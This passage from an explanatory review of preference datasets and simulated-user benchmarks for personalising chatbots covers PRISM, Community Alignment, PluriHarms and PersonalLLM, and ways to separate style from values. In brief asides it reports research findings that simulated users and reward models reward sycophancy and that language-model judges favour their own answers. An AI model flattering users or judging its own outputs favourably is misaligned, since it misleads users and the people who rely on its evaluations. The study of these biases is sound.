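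But leaving the default out also makes ordinary models look less popular than they were. An American who answers seven prompts about traditional and secular values, picking the default six times and the traditional response once, gets a score of 0. They count among the 59% whom the models don't match, even though they preferred an ordinary model's response almost every time.

It might also hide differences between countries. Americans chose the default far more often than Indians did, and choices of the default don't count. Values could explain that difference, but so could a translation that made the default less attractive, or different expectations of a chatbot in the two countries.

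Among the choices that do count, chance probably didn't hide a difference between countries, because an average over 3,000 people has a standard error of only about 0.005. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that the countries look alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political. That is plausible, since someone's belief in God may have little effect on which travel tips they like. If so, a choice labelled "traditional" in this survey may also be weak evidence of a person's convictions.

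### Did the responses differ only in values?

The survey controlled length better than most preference datasets do. The instructions specified two or three sentences for every response, so a preference for shorter responses probably had little influence. Tone, relevance and quality were harder to control. The team chose sets of responses that seemed clearly distinct and equally plausible, but acknowledged that participants may have judged them on something other than values.

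The popularity of the default response suggests that people cared about more than the values expressed. Suppose they cared only about these values, and the default expressed the same values as one of the other responses. People who held those values would then split evenly between the two, so the default could win only about half of the choices even if every participant held them. It won 61% in the US and slightly over half in Italy and France. Perhaps people preferred it because it simply answered the question, while the other responses added a perspective, even to a wedding toast. The default's values may also have been milder than those of the response on the same side, which would weaken this argument.

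Context could also affect choices that look like value judgements. One of the survey's prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" The researchers separately asked GPT-4o for responses to this prompt that expressed diverse values. One response suggested talking through the unfinished task, while another said that life isn't all about productivity. Someone might prefer the first because they believe in hard work, or just because they have a deadline tomorrow.

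And participants were judging replies to other people's prompts. An atheist might pick the spiritual reply to a grieving stranger because they guess that the stranger is religious. That choice would reflect their view of the context rather than their own values.

### When every response expresses the same values

The result about models matters for preference data regardless of what the survey shows about people. Developers usually get candidate responses by running one or more models several times on the same prompt. A setting called temperature adds randomness to the choice of words, so the wording varies, but the responses often express the same attitude. For example, four ordinary GPT-4o responses to the procrastination prompt all began "Of course!" and asked what the user had on their mind or was putting off.

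Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how often a set of four candidate responses included at least one with a given value. They compared ordinary sampling with asking a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values":

| The set includes at least one | Ordinary sampling | Asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional response | 15% | 60% |
| Survival response | 30% | 53% |

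These are averages across models. Raising the temperature didn't reliably increase the range of values.

In the second method, negatively correlated sampling, the model writes all four responses together. Each response depends on the earlier ones, so a secular reply to grief can make the next reply less likely to be secular. With ordinary sampling, the model writes each response independently, so one secular reply has no effect on the next. The instruction didn't mention the Inglehart-Welzel values, but the responses covered all four of them better than those from ordinary sampling.

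Suppose a devout person and an atheist each see four secular replies to the message about loss. The devout person would have liked a mention of faith but picks the warmest reply, and the atheist picks the shortest. Their choices will look like a disagreement about style, and no analysis of those choices could show that the two people disagree about religion.

A typical PRISM participant had six conversations. If the 15% figure applied to them, they would have a 38% chance (0.85⁶) of never seeing a traditional response in an opening turn. Participants would average about 0.9 conversations with such a response, too few for us to learn whether a given participant consistently likes traditional responses.

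### Can a model learn values from PRISM?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this directly by simulating a user with perfectly clear values. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o judge the responses, always picking, for example, the most traditional one. They then trained models on these choices and checked whether the models' responses had become more traditional. If a model can't learn values from choices this consistent, it is unlikely to learn them from real people, who also care about length and accuracy.

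They used three sets of candidate responses. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two of them, one by ordinary sampling and the other by negatively correlated sampling. The third contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models. They also tested four ways of learning from the choices. The simplest put ten examples in the prompt. The other three trained the model to imitate the chosen responses, to favour them over rejected ones, or to write new responses that the judge scored highly.

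The same judge then compared each adapted model's responses with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that the judge saw no overall change. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B when it learned to favour chosen responses over rejected ones:

| Value to learn | One model, ordinary sampling | PRISM's original responses | One model, diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
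| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Across two models, four methods and four values, the diverse responses gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was the smaller model learning survival values from examples in its prompt. The paper's conclusion that standard methods "fail" with ordinary responses is a little too strong. Models trained on PRISM's original responses won 60% to 65% of comparisons on survival values, so they learned something, though much less than they could have.

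Some of the improvement with diverse responses may be superficial. One trained model opened its gardening advice with "For the Traditionalist", then recommended companion planting, drip irrigation and mulch, much like the ordinary versions. The judge may have rewarded the label. When the team later collected the Community Alignment dataset, they told the model to leave out such phrases.

The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with the researchers' labels about 86% of the time on traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% on survival versus self-expression. These mistakes matter less here because the models only had to learn which responses the judge chose, and they did so when the responses differed enough to offer a real choice.

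The experiment didn't use people's preferences, so it can't show how much PRISM's participants disagreed about values. But it changes how we should read the earlier results. Chen and colleagues found hardly any effect of values on PRISM ratings, and *PRISM-X* found no extra benefit from personalisation in conversations about values. Both relied on data in which even a user who cared only about values would have had trouble showing them.

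### What Community Alignment adds

Community Alignment applies this lesson in a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among a default response and three that Llama had written together to represent diverse values. In later turns, Llama wrote all four responses that way. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the responses.

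This overlap lets researchers compare different people's choices among the same responses. But the shared prompts leave out many of the subjects on which values are most likely to clash, because the instructions for writing them excluded politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, among other topics. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and the researchers encouraged them to talk about something that represented their values. However, nobody else normally judged the responses to those prompts, so we can't tell whether other people would have chosen differently.

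Community Alignment still has a fair amount of moral content, probably in part because annotators wrote their own prompts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that examples in which users made claims were more often about morality and relationships in Community Alignment than in HH-RLHF.

Movva and colleagues found that annotators differed most over whether a response used paragraphs or lists, even when the responses deliberately varied in values. This is some evidence that style causes more disagreement than values do in everyday requests, because people here at least had a chance to act on their values. But the comparison is uneven, because it is obvious whether a response is a list, while its values may be faint or irrelevant to the question. Asking a model for diverse values can also change the format, so values and format may vary together.

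### What predicts disagreement about harm?

People's values should matter more when they judge whether a request is harmful than when they choose travel tips. PluriHarms, the dataset in which 100 Americans each rated the same 150 prompts, includes much more information about its raters than most preference datasets. It has ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures, including questionnaires on life values, moral beliefs and empathy. Li and colleagues also had AI models label each prompt with the harms and values it involved.

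They then tested how much of the variation in ratings each kind of information could explain:

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| The rater's traits | 2.3% |
| The rater's traits and combinations of them | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt and the rater's traits | 30.7% |

What a prompt asked for therefore mattered far more than these facts about the rater. Prompts involving crime, self-harm or harm to children got higher ratings, and prompts involving psychological or social harm got lower ones. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

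The 2.3% looks small partly because of the method. A person's traits are the same for all 150 prompts, so on their own they can explain why one person's average rating is higher than another's, but not why two people with the same average disagree about a particular prompt.

People choose different responses when they disagree about priorities, rather than only about how strict to be. Suppose one rater scores two prompts 40 and 60, and a stricter rater scores them 60 and 80. They differ by 20 points on each prompt but agree that the second is worse. A third rater who scores them 60 and 40 has different priorities from the other two, because a difference in strictness can't reverse the order.

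Li and colleagues looked for differences in priorities by testing whether the effect of a prompt's features depended on the rater's traits. They found several statistically significant effects. For example, raters who leaned towards authority and power, rather than equality and care for others, reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to harm to children. Liberals reacted more strongly to harm to children than conservatives did. But all the effects were small. The largest was 0.036 standard deviations, so if ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, a typical difference in the trait would change the effect of a typical difference in the prompt by about one point.

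This suggests that broad measures of people's values poorly predict how they will judge a specific request. Values may still matter, because someone's general attitude to authority may not predict much about their view of a specific question, such as one on avoiding tax. Asking about the particular issue would probably be more informative. Much of the remaining variation may also be chance, since nobody rated the same prompt twice and some raters' judgements looked inconsistent.

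Raters also had to guess the context. One of the prompts they disagreed about most asked which objects academic studies of self-harm mention most often. A rater who pictured a researcher asking might rate it low, while one who pictured a person in distress might rate it high, even if both had the same values and would agree once they knew who was asking.

People's past ratings predicted their other ratings better than their traits did. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions for the other 50 were off by an average of about 20 points out of 100. When they showed it the group's average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points. With a written summary of the person's values, which GPT-4.1 had inferred from the same 100 ratings in a separate prompt, the error was 23 points.

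Personal information reduced the error by about a fifth, a much clearer gain than the per-user models achieved in predicting choices between responses. But part of the gain may come from learning how generously each person rates. If someone rates everything 20 points above the average, a model that learns this can predict their ratings much better without learning anything about what they value. Giving GPT-4.1 only the group's ratings and the person's own average would show how much of the gain comes from this.

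## What can benchmarks with simulated personas show?

Researchers can collect only a few choices from each real person, and they can't look up what that person truly prefers. With simulated users, they can set each user's preferences in advance, collect thousands of choices from each one, and test a new chatbot on the same users a year later. Many studies of personalisation therefore rely on simulated users.

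To build a benchmark with simulated personas, researchers write or sample a set of user profiles. They then have a language model play each user (a simulated persona) and judge responses, or they calculate each user's judgements with a formula. A chatbot scores well if these judgements favour its responses, and a reward model scores well if it predicts the judgements correctly.

### Where the users and their judgements come from

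The simplest profiles are short instructions. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses three pairs of opposing preferences, about technical level, amount of information and friendliness. Taking one preference from each pair gives eight possible users. GPT-4 compared responses according to each user's preferences, and 24 crowdworkers repeated the comparisons.

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 much more detailed profiles. They started from individual records in a US Census Bureau survey, added personality scores, and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle. They took their prompts from PRISM, using GPT-4 to remove questions unlikely to divide opinion, which left 3,868. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing a profile, then rewrote the answer to suit a particular persona. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona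 prefers.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) simulates users with reward models instead of written profiles. The researchers collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts and scored each response with ten existing reward models. Each user is a random set of weights on those models, and the user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores, as in LoRe.

Other benchmarks hide a preference in a long chat history and test whether a chatbot uses it later. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, in which a user might say "I don't like jazz" and, after unrelated conversation, ask what to do in New Orleans. PrefEval has 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions, which the researchers curated with help from language models. PersonaMem, from *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), adds users whose preferences change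 over many sessions.

| Benchmark | Source of the profiles | Source of the judgements | Built-in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | Six written preferences | GPT-4 and crowdworkers | Style |
| PERSONA | Census records, personality scores and GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Mainly values, with some context |
| PersonalLLM | Random weights | Ten reward models | Not specified |
| PrefEval | Preferences written with language models | Claude 3 Sonnet, or an answer key | Mainly context |
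| PersonaMem | Synthetic users with changing histories | An answer key | Mainly context |

Disliking jazz counts as context here because it is a fact about the user that changes which recommendations are useful without changing how the chatbot should phrase them. The labels describe what the designers varied and don't explain why a real person might have the same preference.

Researchers were still using these benchmarks in 2026. *PersonaVLM* (2026) reports results on a shorter version of PersonaMem (589 questions) and a longer one (1,362), and on 1,800 test cases built from the three dimensions in Personalized Soups. It also adds its own benchmark, Persona-MME. In a sample question from *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026), a user mentions loving the "warm, spiced flavor" of mulled wine, and the model must later choose "Warm and Spicy" from four flavours the user might like.

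### A style item and a values item

One of the eight users in Personalized Soups wants a response that is friendly, is very informative and "can be easily understood by an elementary school student". Suppose this user asks two chatbots how vaccines work. GPT-4 compares their answers on each preference separately, giving a chatbot 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If chatbot A's answer is simpler and friendlier but less informative than chatbot B's, chatbot A scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and wins.

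The designers therefore decided both what the user wants and how much each preference matters. A user who cared mainly about getting all the information would have chosen chatbot B.

A sample profile from Castricato and colleagues describes an invented 73-year-old woman who was born in the Philippines and is now a US citizen. She is a retired manager, a Christian and a liberal Democrat who enjoys gardening. Suppose the question is whether the US should admit more immigrants. GPT-4 might first set out both sides, then rewrite its answer to emphasize reuniting families more. The dataset would record that she prefers the second version.

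But nobody has asked such a woman, and she might think other immigrants should wait as long as she did. So the item tests whether a system makes the same guess as GPT-4 about what a liberal immigrant would like to read.

Style also affects these judgements. GPT-4 criticised its first answer using a prompt that described the persona as preferring short answers and included the warning "If you give a long suggestion, they will hate it." It then rewrote the answer using a prompt that called for fewer tokens than the original. If the rewrites were usually shorter, a reward model could match most of the recorded preferences by picking the shorter answer, without using the persona's profile or values.

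### The designers choose the disagreements

A benchmark score shows whether a system can follow the preferences in the benchmark, but not how common those preferences are. Four of the eight simulated users in Personalized Soups want unfriendly responses. That is a reasonable test of whether a chatbot can follow an unusual request, but it seems unlikely that half of all real users want unfriendly responses.

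If a chatbot that is always friendly suited 50% of the simulated users and 95% of the real ones, adapting perfectly to each user's taste would raise the benchmark score by 50 points but help only 5% of real users.

In PersonalLLM, a single number, α, controls how much users disagree. Zollo and colleagues draw each user's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random weights that add up to 1. One measure of how concentrated the weights are is the sum of their squares, which is 1 if a user relies on a single reward model and 0.1 if all ten count equally. With ten reward models, its average is

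average sum of squared weights = (1 + α) / (1 + 10α)

| α | Average sum of squared weights | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | Nearly all copies of one of the ten reward models |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Mostly follow one reward model |
| 10 | 0.11 | Nearly identical to each other |

The main experiments use 0.05. The sum of the squared weights is then about the same as for a user with 82% of their weight on one reward model and 18% on another. The choice of 0.05 isn't based on real people, and the team doesn't claim that the simulated users closely resemble them.

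Zollo and colleagues compared how the simulated users and real people answered US opinion surveys. The distributions of answers matched with a score of 0.839, where 1 is perfect, higher than for any language model in the original survey study. But a match between distributions doesn't mean that any simulated user resembles a particular person. The simulated users also have no demographics, so the scores of 0.834 for Democrats and 0.812 for Republicans come from comparing the same simulated population with each group. OpenAI's small, old ada model scored 0.804 and 0.805 for the same two groups.

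It is also unclear what the simulated users disagree about. The team wanted responses that differed in political viewpoint and culture, but collected them by giving eight ordinary chatbots the same prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that chatbots' responses often express the same values even when the wording differs. So the simulated users may have had few chances to disagree about values. The researchers were encouraged that these users didn't all like long responses or lists, but most PRISM participants favoured both.

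A method can do well on simulated users like these but badly on real people. LoRe, for example, was very accurate on similar simulated users. But after Eldagla and colleagues corrected its data, it did no better on real choices than a reward model with no personal information.

Some researchers use written personas to get more varied judgements, but Zollo and colleagues found that these can produce little variety. Most personas preferred the same response on about 90% of prompts, compared with about half of the prompts for the weighted users. However, Zollo and colleagues gave the personas to a reward model, and Yang found that reward models hardly respond to descriptions of a user. The personas might have disagreed more if a chat model had played them.

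### What a low score can show

Simulated preferences can still reveal what a system can't do. If a chatbot fails to follow a simple stated preference, it will probably struggle with vaguer ones.

Zhao and colleagues found such failures in models from 2024. When ten turns of unrelated conversation separated a user's stated preference from the question, most models followed fewer than 10% of the preferences. Adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider what the user had said often helped a lot. On restaurant questions, it raised the share of preferences followed from 7% to 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 50% to 98% for o1-preview. The models had the information but didn't apply it unless prompted. Newer models may well do better.

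These low scores don't show how often a chatbot would disappoint real users, because the researchers wrote each question so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. A person who dislikes jazz will ask many questions unrelated to jazz, and a chatbot that ignores the preference will answer those well.

### Do simulated users choose as people do?

Castricato and colleagues report that GPT-4, when playing a persona, preferred the answer rewritten for that persona 96% of the time. GPT-4 had also written that answer, so this mostly shows that it is consistent with itself.

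They also recruited 80 people to play 20 of the personas, four people to each. GPT-4's agreement with these participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which is high. But participants were told to answer as the persona would, not give their own preferences. The result shows that people and GPT-4 have similar ideas of what a described person would like, and those ideas could come from the same stereotypes.

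Simulated and human judges can disagree even when they are told exactly what to look for. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 gave the highest average win rate to their method, which combines models trained on separate preferences, while crowdworkers gave it to a single model trained on all the preference combinations. GPT-4 also preferred a model prompted with the user's preferences to one trained with ordinary RLHF in 62% of decided comparisons, compared with 47% for the crowdworkers.

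*PRISM-X* compared simulated users with the people they were meant to represent. In the human experiment, fine-tuned models beat the others, but personal tuning added little. The researchers also had GPT-4o play each returning participant, using the person's demographics, description of an ideal AI and account of their own values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In another, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

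The researchers measured how well individual rankings matched with Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs, so

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and random rankings average 0. As a reference point, the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by that participant's own ratings.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
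|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The share of pairs follows from tau if there are no ties.

The overall results matched people's much better. When the researchers combined all the rankings into one strength score per model, the simulated and human scores had a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4o read the participants' conversations and 0.98 when it had its own conversations. But a high correlation is easier to get with only four models. When GPT-4o read the participants' conversations, it also put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one, while people ranked them the other way round. That comparison matters most to a study of personalisation, though the gap was small among people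 too.

Someone who read no profiles and always guessed the most popular model would have predicted people's favourites about as well as GPT-4o did after holding its own simulated conversations. The odds of ranking first, relative to the base model, were 1.7 for the personalised model, 1.6 for the pooled one and 0.8 for the prompted one, which implies that the personalised model was the favourite in about 33% of cases (1.7 / (1.7 + 1.6 + 0.8 + 1)).

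GPT-4o could get the overall ranking right because it shared many of people's general preferences. Both it and the participants favoured longer, more specific and more sycophantic conversations, by similar amounts. A simulator that captures what people usually like can rank chatbots well on average even if it captures almost nothing about individuals. Researchers could test how much the profiles contributed by giving GPT-4o another participant's profile and checking whether its predictions got worse.

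The 0.57 yardstick is based on ratings and rankings from the same sitting, so it doesn't show whether people would give the same ranking a week later. If people often change their minds, even a perfect simulator of their lasting preferences would score below 0.57.

### How the simulated users' biases differed

GPT-4o was far more sensitive than people to the order in which it saw the models:

| Ranked best when shown | First | Last |
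|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 45% | 7% |

This helps explain why the overall results looked better than the individual ones. The researchers randomised the order, so each model benefited equally from being first and the bias largely cancelled out in the averages. But in a single ranking, the bias could easily outweigh the persona's preferences.

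When GPT-4o generated the topics, they were often general policy questions such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the real participants raised abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and UK immigration. Simulated conversations may therefore miss the subjects on which people's values clash most. Castricato and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions that real people had asked.

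Simulated users also talked differently from people. On scales from 1 to 10, they were more sycophantic towards the chatbot (3.4 compared with 1.2) and wrote less naturally (2.3 compared with 7.3). They repeated details from their profiles more often (3.6 compared with 1.4). It may be easier to adapt a chatbot's responses to someone who repeatedly states their preferences than to a person who writes half a sentence. Simulated users also resembled one another more than people did, particularly when discussing their emotional wellbeing.

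These results come from GPT-4o with a fairly simple prompt. *PRISM-X* mentions more advanced simulators, including some trained to match real people's behaviour, which may do better. They would need the same test against individual choices, because a good match on average is weak evidence that they can stand in for a particular person.

### Sixty real readers

A dataset of real people can also have enough choices per person to study individual taste. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each read 100 pairs of short literary texts and pick the one they preferred in each pair. The texts were mostly 150-word extracts from novels, stories and poems by human writers, and some were by language models. Participants also answered 34 survey questions about their reading habits and tastes.

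People agreed with each other very little. A small language model trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted that person's preferences with 75.8% accuracy, and about 15 choices were enough for roughly 70%. The best accuracy for predicting the majority's choice was 67.7%, which a language model could match without seeing any of the data. The 75.8% and 67.7% figures measure success at different tasks, so the 8-point difference between them isn't the gain from personalisation. Part of the 75.8% may also reflect tastes that most readers share.

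People's descriptions of their tastes were much less useful than their past choices for predicting which text they would pick. Adding survey answers to a model trained only on one person's choices didn't necessarily improve it. So even when a benchmark starts from an accurate written profile of someone's tastes, the profile may not show which text they would pick.

Individual taste seems easier to learn here than from chatbot responses, where personal weights added almost nothing even for Community Alignment's most active annotators. One likely reason is that a Renaissance poem and a Reddit story differ far more than two answers from the same chatbot. Readers also had no task to complete, so their immediate needs probably mattered less. The results therefore show that people can have learnable tastes in writing, but not that those tastes determine which answer they prefer to a practical question,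 such as one about a mortgage.

Collecting many choices from each person limits how many people a study can include. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 people playing interactive stories. The sample is much broader than 60 readers, but it averages only about five choices per person, so it can show how players differ as a group better than what any one of them likes.

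## How do studies confuse style with values, and how can the two be separated?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed that people can't reveal their values when every response expresses the same ones. But responses that express different values usually differ in other ways too. A cautious answer tends to be longer than a permissive one, so a reader who rejects it may be objecting to its caution or its length.

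### When a cautious answer is also a long one

Suppose a user dislikes long answers and has no view on how cautious a chatbot should be. If both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the user's weight is −1 on length and 0 on caution. Across the responses, length and caution have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher who measures only caution and uses it to predict the user's ratings will get a slope of

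weight on caution + correlation × weight on length = 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5

The user therefore appears to dislike caution. If the researcher also measures length and includes both features in the regression, it gives the correct estimates of −1 for length and 0 for caution.

The same mistake can create a false disagreement about values. If another user likes long answers (a weight of +1) and doesn't care about caution either, the researcher estimates their weight on caution as +0.5. The two users then appear to disagree about caution, though neither cares about it.

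Measuring length helps only if the dataset includes enough short cautious answers and long permissive ones. If r is the correlation between length and caution, the variance of an estimated weight grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.5, the researcher needs a third more comparisons for the same precision, and at 0.95 about ten times as many.

It is also hard for reward models to separate two qualities that usually appear together in their training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, simulated choices that depended mostly on how well a response followed instructions and partly on how truthful it was. They trained reward models on datasets with different correlations between these two qualities, then tested them on data where the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in training,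 but 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem. In the real dataset they started from, the correlation is 0.63.

### When length expresses the value

Controlling for length can also hide a real preference about values. Suppose a user believes a chatbot should take moral questions seriously by presenting each side properly. A researcher labels answers as one-sided or even-handed, and the even-handed ones tend to be longer (again a correlation of 0.5). The extra words in this dataset are all further arguments, so length measures how fully an answer treats the question, while the label records only whether both sides appear.

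If the user's rating rises by 1 for each standard deviation of length, a regression on the label alone gives the label a weight of 0.5. Adding length to the regression reduces the label's weight to 0 and gives length a weight of 1. The researcher would conclude that the user just likes long answers, although length mattered to the user only because of the arguments the longer answers contained.

Someone who enjoys any long answer would produce the same numbers. To tell these two users apart, the researcher would have to show them answers made long by padding.

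Changing the length of an answer may also change the values it expresses. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that language models expressed in short answers and in long ones. So a developer who asks a model to be brief, to control for length, may end up studying different values.

### Refusals, prompts and lists of reasons

A refusal has both a tone and a moral stance, so a vote against it could be an objection to either. For example, if a chatbot replies that spying on a partner is shameful and that it won't help, someone who agrees with the refusal may still vote against the reply because of its scolding tone.

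People's values also influence what they ask about. Suppose people who campaign on immigration mostly ask about immigration, the chatbot usually hedges its answers, and the campaigners keep choosing the most direct one. Other users mostly ask for recipes, which contain no hedging, so their choices don't show whether they prefer directness too. A per-user model could learn that campaigners have an unusual preference for directness, when everyone might choose the same way if they asked about immigration.

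Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the HH-RLHF dataset to simulate an extreme case. Some simulated users judged responses by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. When each group wrote only the kind of prompt that matched its goal, reward models correctly predicted just under 55% of choices on the other kind, even though the researchers gave the models each user's goal. Accuracy improved when the training data included users who judged responses to both kinds of prompt. Training the model to ignore the type of prompt also helped, but only when the two groups' prompts overlapped.

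A list of reasons can also leave out values, as Zhang and colleagues' categories for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 do. The same problem arises when annotators pick the reasons themselves. An annotator who rejects an answer because it calls abortion a right will probably tick "inaccurate" if the only options are "too long", "badly formatted", "inaccurate" and "unsafe". Adding an option such as "I disagree with its position" would help, though people who are sure of their views may sincerely consider the opposite view inaccurate.

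### Correcting votes for style

Some leaderboards now adjust for style statistically. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model behind LMArena's rankings:

chance that A wins = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + sum over style features k of γ_k × difference in feature k)

The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and γ_k is the weight that voters give to feature k. The difference in length is divided by the two responses' combined length, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short response. The result is 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520.

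Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. So style accounted for part of some chatbots' popularity.

However, "substance" here means everything the style features don't measure, so a chatbot's adjusted strength still combines its accuracy, its values and any unmeasured style. The adjustment may also remove some substance, since working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge.

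*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. After this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. In Arena's votes, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had typed requests like "Roast me". Those users asked for an insulting tone, so a fixed weight on tone treats a difference in context as a general taste.

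*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The paper predicts GPT-4's choices from which chatbot answered, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero to estimate how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

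Before the correction, one version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, it won 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

AlpacaEval's length correction needs both long and short answers from every chatbot, but *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a chatbot's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, its win rate at equal length is mostly a guess. AlpacaEval's judge is a language model, so these results show how to make its verdicts less sensitive to length but don't explain why human readers disagree.

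### Changing one feature by rewriting

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the response itself. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite responses to change one attribute, such as length or sentiment, and measured how a reward model's score changed. However, the rewriter also changes other things.

One demonstration used film reviews in which typos were added only to reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model scored one of these reviews −7.6. The rewriter changed the opening so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest, absurdly, that the reward model penalises opening vowels by 2 points.

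RATE therefore rewrites the response a second time to restore the original attribute, and compares the two rewrites. In the example, the second rewrite again began with a vowel, still had no typos and also scored −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel is then zero, as it should be.

When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to widely used reward models, length had much less effect on their scores than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested. Some of the apparent bias towards length may therefore come from other differences between the responses.

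RATE works if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. That is plausible for typos, but less so for values. A rewriter may add warnings when it makes an answer more cautious and delete them when it makes an answer more permissive, and the resulting difference in length wouldn't cancel out.

More specific rewriting instructions may help. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) told the rewriter to keep roughly the same length when turning a vague answer into a precise one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead rewrote both answers in the same style. This reduced language-model judges' bias towards their own answers (from 18.7% to 7.2% for one small Llama model) but didn't eliminate it, so the content probably contributed to the bias.

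These experiments all tested models. Researchers could show the same rewritten pairs to people, but would first need to check that the rewriting had changed only what they intended.

### Training a reward model to ignore style

Another approach is to stop the reward model from learning about style in the first place. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalised a reward model during training if its scores were correlated with features such as length and sycophancy. (They named their method PRISM, but it has no connection to the PRISM dataset.)

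The final scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Accuracy was 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 87.0% for the next best method, and 71.0% on the more difficult RM-Bench, compared with 70.1%. But on RM-Bench's hardest items, accuracy was 46.9%, compared with 53.0% for the best other method.

Removing the correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length can also introduce an error. Suppose users care only about even-handedness, with a weight of 1, and longer answers are usually more even-handed (a correlation of 0.5). An accurate reward model's scores would then have a correlation of 0.5 with length. To bring this to zero while keeping the weight on even-handedness, the model would need a weight of −0.5 on length, which would penalise long answers even though users don't object to length.

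### Why a shared correction doesn't explain disagreement

Most of these methods correct a bias that everyone is assumed to share. LMArena, for example, estimates one set of style weights for all voters. This can improve a ranking of chatbots without explaining why two voters disagree.

Suppose one voter is indifferent to length and another likes it, with weights of 0 and 2. Neither cares about caution, which again has a correlation of 0.5 with length. The shared weight on length is 1, the average of the two. A researcher then estimates how each voter feels about caution:

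| Estimated weight on caution | Indifferent to length | Likes length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for length | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared correction for length | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Separate correction for each voter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shared correction correctly brings the average estimate to zero but leaves the apparent disagreement about caution as large as before. It also makes the voter who is indifferent to length look averse to caution. This could easily happen in practice, because PRISM's participants differed in how much they rewarded length. Only a separate correction for each voter solves the problem, and that requires many choices from each one.

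### An experiment that would separate them

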